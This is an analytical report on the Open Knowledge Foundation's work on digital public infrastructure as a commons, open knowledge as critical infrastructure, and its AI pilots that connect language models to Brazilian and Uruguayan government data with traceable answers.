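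The paper keeps a role for the state, which would fund the commons, bring participants together, regulate them, enforce the rules and use the resulting services. The state would also make companies contribute to what they use. The GNU General Public License, the share-alike licence that covers Linux, achieves some of this for software, but according to the paper, DPI needs reciprocity throughout its legal basis and not just in its licences.

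### Ostrom's conditions and the rules for DPI

The brief takes nine conditions for a successful commons from Ostrom's work: clear boundaries for participants, clear responsibilities, shared responsibilities, monitoring, graduated sanctions, ways to resolve disputes, shared goals, shared leadership, and "nested enterprises", which are smaller governing bodies inside larger ones. Graduated sanctions start small and grow with repeated offences, so that one mistake does not drive a member out.

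The brief leaves out two of Ostrom's eight principles. One is that rules should fit local conditions, which the brief covers elsewhere when it calls for local adaptation. The other is that outside authorities should recognise a community's right to make its own rules. This omission is more serious, because a commons that runs a national system would exist only as long as the government allowed it to.

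The authors then set out rules for DPI:

- All software is open source. Technical standards are open and royalty-free, and open standards bodies maintain them.
- Auditors regularly examine the social, economic and environmental effects, and the public can read the results.
- Personal data receives a high standard of protection. Other data serves the public, and no commercial supplier gets preferred access to it.
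- A body independent of all suppliers and other participants resolves disputes.
- Human overseers have the legal and technical power to override an automatic system when it would cause injustice.
- The public takes part at every level, through consultations on laws and a larger role in setting standards. People with little technical skill or access can seek redress in person or by telephone.
- Data carries a commons licence, such as the one that Benhamou and Dulong de Rosnay proposed.

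Several of these rules correspond to Ostrom's conditions. For example, audits are a form of monitoring, and public participation is a form of shared leadership. But none of the rules includes a sanction. The brief does not specify what would happen if a supplier got a bad audit for giving itself early access to payment data.

The open source rule may also be broader than intended, since it covers all software "required for or involved in" the infrastructure. Taken literally, that includes the operating systems on citizens' phones. The rule doesn't settle the dispute over the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), so it is unclear whether a system that matches faces to identity records would need public training data to count as open source.

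### An identity system from another country

Suppose a country adopts an identity system whose software another government offers free of charge. Officials from the two governments could simply sign an agreement, let the donor's engineers install the software and hire a company to host the records. The brief's rules would divide up the decisions. It does not name the bodies that would take them, so this table is one way of applying it:

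| Decision | Who decides | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Which services may require the identity number | The adopting country's parliament | Public consultation before the law passes |
| What goes into the shared code | A joint body of the countries that use it | Open source code, which each country can change for itself |
| How cards and readers communicate | An open standards body | No royalties, so any manufacturer can compete |
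| Who may see personal records | Parliament, with a data protection authority | No preferred access for the host or the donor |
| Whether the system treats people fairly | Independent auditors | Published findings |
| What happens when a scanner rejects someone | A local official, then an independent tribunal | Power to override the machine |

For example, a farm worker's fingerprints may have worn away. Under an ordinary contract, the clerk might see only that the scanner found no match, and have no way to record that the worker is who she says she is. These rules would let the clerk confirm her identity with other evidence. If the clerk refused, the worker could appeal to someone who neither runs the system nor profits from it.

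Sharing decisions this widely takes time, and the brief acknowledges that decentralised decision-making could be difficult to implement, particularly in "vastly heterogeneous demographics". Communities might disagree, for instance, about whether a card should show religion or which scripts it should use for names. Delegation would help with some matters, since a technical team can repair a security flaw overnight without consulting anybody. But the abstract also says that a commons would speed up the benefits of DPI and reduce "governance complexities", which is hard to reconcile with the acknowledged difficulty. The brief recommends that G20 countries test different governance models alongside the systems they fund and compare the results. Until someone does so, the claim about speed is untested.

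Surveillance is a bigger problem for the proposal. An identity number that appears in every database lets officials link a person's medical, banking and travel records, and they can do this just as easily with open source software. The brief's rules are more specific about suppliers than about governments. It demands high data protection standards, but it does not limit what a state may collect or forbid it to link records. An independent court and a strong data protection authority could impose such limits, but a country that has both has less need for the brief.

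Companies can also regain control of an open system. Schoemaker and Gates note that growing private interest in DPI has raised concerns about control and vendor lock-in. In the identity example, the country would be free to read and change the code but might have no engineers able to do so, and would then depend on whoever maintained it. Musoni, in *The political economy of digital public infrastructure in Africa*, asks who benefits from the systems that African governments are adopting. Mila Samdub compared the promises of DPI in India, Brazil and the European Union with how governments had designed it. Chandrasekhar helped to present this research at Open Future's *Webinar on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026).

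*Envisioning Digital Public Infrastructures as Commons*, a November 2026 white paper by the same four authors as the 2024 brief, covers the same subject. They published it through The Sharing Shift, which also lists the brief among its work and has given evidence on digital sovereignty to a French parliamentary committee.

### Open knowledge as critical infrastructure

The T20 brief concerns identity and payments. OKFN has also been working with the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, to get governments to give open knowledge similar attention and treat it as critical digital infrastructure (CDI). Ávila and Amalia Toledo, who leads the Wikimedia Foundation's public policy work in Latin America and the Caribbean, define CDI as the essential software, standards, data systems and information that perform public functions on which society depends.

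The two organisations opened the discussion on 25 November 2025 at a working breakfast during the DPGA's annual meeting in Brasília. Participants came from governments, civil society and international organisations. Their ideas included making publicly funded research and data open by default, protecting Wikipedia and similar platforms as strategic assets, and including knowledge in national DPI strategies. They also wanted technology companies to help pay for the open resources they use.

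Ávila and Toledo argue for acting now because wars, floods and fires are destroying archives, sometimes before anyone has inventoried them. They add that governments digitising their services often concentrate on automating paperwork and neglect old technical studies and policy records, so institutions lose the knowledge in them.

They argue that AI models learn mostly from places with well-funded, digitised and open collections. If a government doesn't invest in such collections, they say, its languages, local history and technical expertise will be missing from the training data, and AI tools will misrepresent its people or leave them out. This is plausible, since a model can't learn from records that exist only on paper. But publishing the records doesn't oblige a developer to use them or to test how well its model handles the country's languages, so a government might need to fund that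 work as well.

By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted to the strain that AI crawlers put on collections already online. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *A Call to Treat Open Knowledge as Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes repositories as "overwhelmed by aggressive scraping". Invest in Open Infrastructure, a non-profit that studies the funding of open research tools, has examined the same problem. A notice of its report, *Invest in Open Infrastructure (IoI) Publishes Landscape Scan* (2026), lists digital archives, open access journals, scientific data repositories and preprint servers among the collections in the digital commons. Universities, non-profits, governments and volunteers maintain most of them.

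The two arguments about AI are in some tension. Ávila and Toledo want neglected regions to appear in training data, but the more material a government digitises and opens, the more AI companies can take without paying. The CDI proposal could serve both aims if companies helped pay to maintain what they crawl. Otherwise, public money for bigger servers would partly subsidise the companies' crawling.

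The organisations launched their report, *Recognizing Open Knowledge Systems as Critical Digital Infrastructure*, at the DPGA's meeting in Paris. They call on governments to give "eligible" open knowledge systems formal CDI status. OKFN did not explain the eligibility test when it announced the report. The earlier proposals suggest that it would cover Wikipedia, libraries, archives and museums, as well as the repositories and databases of government agencies and public research bodies. A test that broad would make it hard for a finance ministry to know what it was promising to support.

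Governments would have a duty to invest in, maintain and protect these systems, as with water and electricity. The Open Knowledge Foundation and the Wikimedia Foundation planned a workshop in Paris where participants would map their own roles in open knowledge systems and test the framework against national crises. They intended to seek more comments at the UN Internet Governance Forum in Nairobi in December 2026.

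Critical status can also impose duties on operators. In the European Union, for example, operators of essential services must meet security requirements and report serious incidents. Unlike a water company, a volunteer-run archive may not have the staff to do this. The proposal would work better if governments paid for compliance or exempted small projects.

State protection could also become state control. *Openness & Digital Sovereignty* (Downes, 2026) quotes a warning from Anna Tumadóttir of Creative Commons that open infrastructure can become dependent on "the priorities of a particular government or administration". Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher on online learning, replies that public agencies and state-owned corporations already run most key infrastructure, and that the public can replace managers who run it badly. His answer works better for a server network than for an encyclopedia,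 whose editors may need to publish things the government dislikes.

Even a sympathetic government can do harm without meaning to censor anyone. Brazil belongs to the DPGA and hosted the meeting where the CDI discussion began, yet Peschanski, Toledo and Silva (2026) argue in *Wikipedia Isn't Big Tech, and Brazil's Platform Rules Should Say So* that its approach to regulating platforms risks undermining Wikipedia. Ávila and Toledo do say that communities such as Indigenous peoples have a right to manage their own cultural data, and that the state has a duty to protect it. A CDI law would need to turn that right into a guarantee of editorial independence, and to keep funding out of the control of officials who might use it as leverage.

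### "Open by design" at the United Nations

Ávila has taken some of these ideas to two UN working groups, one on data governance and the other on safeguards for DPI. In her 2025 post she said she would propose an "open by design" principle for the datasets and systems that digital societies come to depend on. A sensible version would require open code and standards, public documentation and a way for people to challenge decisions, much as the T20 brief does. It can't require publishing everything, because identity and health records must stay private.

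The data governance group belongs to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) and has 27 state and 27 non-state members. IT for Change's *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work* describes the four tracks the group followed: basic principles of data governance, interoperability between data systems, sharing the benefits of data, and safe data flows, including across borders. The benefit-sharing track is closest to OKFN's concerns about extraction. According to ODET, the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies, member states asked for practical examples after the first meetings, and a workshop in February 2026 brought members together with people who run data commons.

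In a passage quoted by the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a first draft of the group's progress report says that AI systems depend on "data quality, provenance, transparency, and accountability" and calls for coordinated governance of data and AI. This overlaps with what Ávila wanted, but does not include a duty to make systems open.

The group was still preparing its report to the General Assembly at its eighth meeting, in Geneva on 4 and 5 November 2026, according to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. A week later, the Open Knowledge Foundation reported that Ávila had "helped close" the group, but did not say what the group had concluded or whether members had accepted her principle.

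## The Tech We Want and AI Learning Labs

OKFN wants technology to be useful, simple, long-lasting and focused on solving people's real problems, and it can apply this standard to the software it builds. It set the standard in August 2024, when it launched a series of projects called The Tech We Want (Open Knowledge Foundation, 2024). It complained that technology had become complex, wasteful and expensive, and that affordable, accessible and sustainable software was rare even in the open movement.

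Simplicity affects who controls a system, because a town council with one developer can probably maintain a small program but needs a contractor for a complicated one. The standard is much vaguer than the Open Definition, though, because OKFN has no test for whether a program is simple enough, and a developer could call almost anything useful.

OKFN held an online summit on 17 and 18 October 2024, with 43 speakers from 23 countries and more than 700 registered participants. In the panel summarised in OKFN's *The Tech We Want is Political*, Ávila and speakers from IT for Change, the DPGA and Jokkolabs Banjul in Gambia discussed how public governance and investment could make technology more democratic. They also discussed digital sovereignty in Africa and the political will needed for fair technological progress. The sustainability panel discussed whether software development can serve both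 people and the planet, and how to get beyond a choice between predictions of disaster and greenwashing. OKFN's *The Tech We Want Online Summit* (2024) defines sustainable technology broadly, to include long life, affordable maintenance and economical use of resources.

The programme listed 15 demonstrations, including low-cost weather stations for the mountains of Kyrgyzstan, an Indian unit that checks recordings for AI manipulation, and Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online services' terms. Zettlr, a text editor for academics, fits the standard well because it works with plain files on the user's computer and collects no usage data. MOSIP, a platform for national identity systems that more than 20 countries are adopting, may be useful and long-lasting, but few people would call it simple.

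A second summit, in July 2025, was for non-technical professionals. OKFN then published two field guides, one on building public interest technology with communities (September 2025) and one on governing it with them (December 2025).

### The Open Data Editor

The Open Data Editor is OKFN's open source desktop application for finding and fixing errors in tables without writing code. Like CKAN, it is a recognised digital public good.

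OKFN added AI features to the editor that used OpenAI's models. Del Boca (2025), OKFN's technical lead, helped to explain that these features were optional and that the editor shared only a table's metadata with OpenAI, such as its column names, and not its entries. This protects most of what a user would want to keep private, but a column name like "HIV status" in a clinic's file reveals something by itself.

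OKFN also planned to let the editor use open source language models that run locally, so no data would need to leave the user's computer. But a model small enough for an ordinary laptop is usually less capable, and many of the organisations OKFN wants to help have old laptops.

Open Knowledge Nepal has used the editor's approach to audit datasets. GovInsider's *Why AI governance starts with data management* reports that this fixed 95% of errors and reduced the time needed to fix them. The article doesn't give the number of datasets or errors, so the 95% figure is hard to judge.

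### The AI Learning Labs

OKFN launched AI Learning Labs in April 2026 with four planned pilots and funding from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. It aims to turn experiments into methods that other organisations can repeat, and to publish free teaching material in several languages.

In one lab, the #semanticClimate team built CABot, a chatbot that answers questions about climate change using Climate Academy material. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a chosen collection for relevant passages and a language model uses them to write an answer. OKFN's *New Course* (2026) describes the 35-lesson course the team created from this experience. The lessons cover why models invent facts, how to build the chatbot, and how to evaluate it in different languages.

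Another lab worked with AVANCSO, a social science research association in Guatemala. The anthropologist Alejandro Flores-Aguilar wrote the resulting guide for documentation centres, many of which still hold their collections on paper. OKFN's *New Field Guide* (2026) explains that a misread surname or a lost page link can prevent people from tracing an AI answer to its source. Flores-Aguilar also distinguishes permission to archive a document from permission to split it up, recombine it or generate text from it. For example, someone who let a researcher store an interview in 1990 did not agree to have a chatbot paraphrase it.

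### Asking a government portal a question

The most fully documented pilot connected AI to government data in Brazil and Uruguay. OKFN worked on it with Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General and AGESIC, Uruguay's digital government agency. In *Brazil and OKFN partner to enable citizens to talk to national data* (2026), OKFN promised that people would be able to ask questions in ordinary language and trace the answers to official datasets.

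Each government chose data that people often ask about. Brazil chose parliamentary amendments, through which members of Congress direct public spending. Uruguay chose its National Energy Balance, which covers energy imports, generation and installed capacity.

The pilots use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to data sources and other programs. An MCP server gives a model a set of "tools", which here are small programs that retrieve particular data. OKFN's *mcp-ckan*, an early version of the code, lets a portal's administrators install their own tools, so the model does not have to write a database query for each question.

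Suppose someone asks how Uruguay's energy imports have changed over ten years. Del Boca and Vázquez (2026), in *IA Trazable para datos públicos*, outline the path such a question takes:

1. The user types the question into a chat window.
2. A language model interprets it and chooses a tool, using written descriptions of what each tool does.
3. The tool retrieves the import figures from the energy dataset and returns them in raw form.
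4. The model interprets the figures and writes an answer.
5. The user sees the answer, with any tables or charts and a link to the dataset.

At the second step, the model may choose the wrong tool or use one on a question that the data cannot answer. At the third step, the tool may retrieve the correct column and still mislead. "Imports" might include energy that only passes through Uruguay, and the latest figures might be provisional. The tool might also read an outdated copy of the dataset.

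The best example of an error at the fourth step comes from the pilot. When asked about changes in the energy data, the system offered "climate factors" as part of the explanation, although the dataset contained no climate data. OKFN's *MCP for open data portals* (2026) uses the case to show that a link to the source doesn't prevent a model from adding claims that the source doesn't support. A reader who follows the link and finds the right figures may even be more likely to believe the unsupported explanation.

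OKFN's remedy was to have people who knew the data review the answers. The governments supplied frequently asked questions, which the team used as test cases, and the team rewrote the tool descriptions when the model misinterpreted something. This should work well for common questions but offers less protection for unexpected ones. In June 2026, OKFN was still asking how much made-up information the model would produce once real users arrived.

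According to Del Boca and Vázquez, the reviews also encouraged experts who used the system to look for more data to add, because they noticed that missing answers were often due to missing data.

OKFN publicly describes the finished assistant with more confidence than it describes the pilots. *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* contrasts the assistant with chatbots that invent facts and promises "full data provenance and traceability". It also says every answer has a trail to the "source record". The earlier announcements promised a trail to the dataset, which is much less specific when a table has thousands of rows.

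### Why OKFN's technical lead doesn't trust AI

Patricio Del Boca published his doubts a month before OKFN announced the Brazilian pilot. "We don't trust AI," he wrote in *An honest reflection on the integration of LLMs into open data portals* (2026), and gave five reasons:

- Language models are not designed to state facts, so people can't rely on what they produce.
- Nobody can see which data led to an answer or reproduce the reasoning, which may change each time.
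- Models write unreliable database queries. He put the accuracy of commercial models at about 50%.
- They predict words and do not know things. His example was a model that added up a list of numbers and got 42 instead of 41.
- They rarely admit that they don't know, and will overuse any available tool to produce an answer.

His solution was to use conventional data engineering to find the information and a language model only to present it. This explains why the pilots rely on tools that people wrote in advance.

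The objections about queries and arithmetic are now the most outdated, because models have become much better at writing and running code. Developers on OKFN's own forum have had good results with the approach he rejected. In Kannika Thaimai's discussion, *Is traceability enough when AI answers questions about open data?*, a member of Open Knowledge Nepal reported that its assistant uses database queries for all calculations, which made its answers much more reliable. A developer from datHere, a company that works with CKAN, described a system in which the AI writes a program to answer each question. Anyone can rerun the program, a second model criticises the draft, and people approve the final answer. The company restricts this system to internal staff for now.

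These designs can handle questions that nobody wrote a tool for. OKFN's design is less flexible, but a government can inspect every tool before the public uses it, which matters if the answers are to count as official information. Del Boca's fifth objection has held up better than the others. The model that brought up "climate factors" had the right data, but its answer still went beyond what the data supported. OKFN's design did not prevent this because the model writes the final text.

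### Attribution and provenance

Attribution means naming a source, while provenance is a record that lets a reader trace an answer back to that source. "Source: Government of Uruguay" would be attribution, but it would not help a reader much in checking an import figure. To check the figure, the reader needs to know which dataset and version the system used, and preferably which rows and what calculation.

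Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI* notes that when a system cites a retrieved document as support for a claim, the citation does not prove that the document caused the model to make the claim. The model may also have drawn on its training, and methods for tracing an output to training data become unreliable as models grow. The Brazilian and Uruguayan pilots avoid much of this problem for figures, which the tool retrieves directly, but not for explanations.

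OKFN wants the DPG Standard, the DPGA's test for digital public goods, to make attribution normal in AI systems. It planned to present the pilots at a session on the subject in Paris in November 2026, as an example of going beyond attribution to provenance. Attribution gives the makers of a dataset credit and perhaps visitors, while provenance lets a journalist check a number. A system could provide one without the other. OKFN is also preparing a proposal for standard citations across AI tools, according to Thaimai (2026), in *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data*.

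To show the need for this, the Open Knowledge Foundation cited research that found no attribution in more than 30% of answers from leading consumer AI tools, and inaccurate citations 72% of the time. Its announcement did not name the research, but Creative Commons credits the first figure to a study led by the AI Disclosures Project.

That study, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), analysed about 14,000 answers collected in March and April 2025 from LMArena, a website where people compare AI models. The answers came from 11 models with web search from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the number of pages the system cited from the number of relevant pages it had visited. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, and 34% of its answers involved no web search at all. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant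 pages per question but cited only three or four.

The researchers did not test whether citations were accurate, so the 72% must come from elsewhere. The 30% also needs some care because the models were answering on a comparison site rather than in the companies' consumer apps, some questions may not have needed a source, and the data is more than 18 months old. The study is still good evidence for OKFN's main point, because the large differences between systems suggest that developers can choose to credit more of what they use.

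A change to the DPG Standard would have little direct effect on those developers, because the standard applies to projects that seek recognition as digital public goods, and Google does not need that recognition for Gemini. The change could matter more if governments made attribution a condition of buying AI systems.

### Which models the pilots use, and what they achieved

OKFN does not seem to have said which language models the pilots use. Gustavo Suárez of AGESIC said his team was testing "various LLMs" and that the challenge was to make token consumption sustainable. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process, and suppliers usually charge by the token. A popular public service that uses a language model could therefore become expensive to run, unlike a web page with a table.

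If the model belongs to a large AI company, the pilots recreate some of the dependence that OKFN criticises, but their design limits it. OKFN publishes the code, the governments keep their data, and in *New Uruguay OKFN partnership* (2026) OKFN promised not to tie the system to any single model. The protocol, MCP, is also less of a concern because its creator, Anthropic, has donated it to the Linux Foundation, as Padilla notes in *Maintaining Truth in a Generative AI Era*. Changing models would still take work, because the team refined its tool descriptions by watching how models misread them, and a new model might misread them differently.

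Two days after the pilots' final event, OKFN announced a partnership with GreenPT, a European AI platform that runs on renewable energy. *Open Knowledge and GreenPT Partner to Advance Sustainable AI* (2026) says OKFN's staff and network will get access to the platform and share credits for using its models. OKFN hopes this will help communities in the Global South use AI without giving their data to Big Tech. The partners plan at least one joint case study. OKFN has not said that the Brazilian or Uruguayan systems will move to GreenPT.

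GreenPT claims that its data centres use 1.25 units of energy for every unit that reaches the computers, compared with a global average of 1.54, and that smaller models cut the computing it needs by 40 to 50%. The saving from smaller models depends on whether they can do the job. Through the partnership, OKFN depends on a smaller company whose values it prefers instead of a very large one. That may be an improvement, but a community that builds a service on donated credits will have to find another way to pay for it if the credits run out.

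OKFN appears to have published no accuracy or usage results from the pilots, such as the share of questions the assistant answered correctly, how often it added unsupported explanations, or how many people used it. *New Field Guide* (2026), OKFN's introduction to its September guide *Connecting AI to Government Data*, concludes that clear provenance helps improve access to public data but gives no measurement. It mentions that the guide covers how to check arithmetic, how to separate facts from interpretation, and the limits of the experiment.

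As Del Boca and Vázquez say, testing a system like this is difficult because reviewers need time and knowledge of the subject. But Siebenmann, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) formally evaluated a similar assistant for government map data in *OGD4All*. OKFN already has the governments' frequently asked questions and could publish them with the assistant's answers and the experts' corrections.
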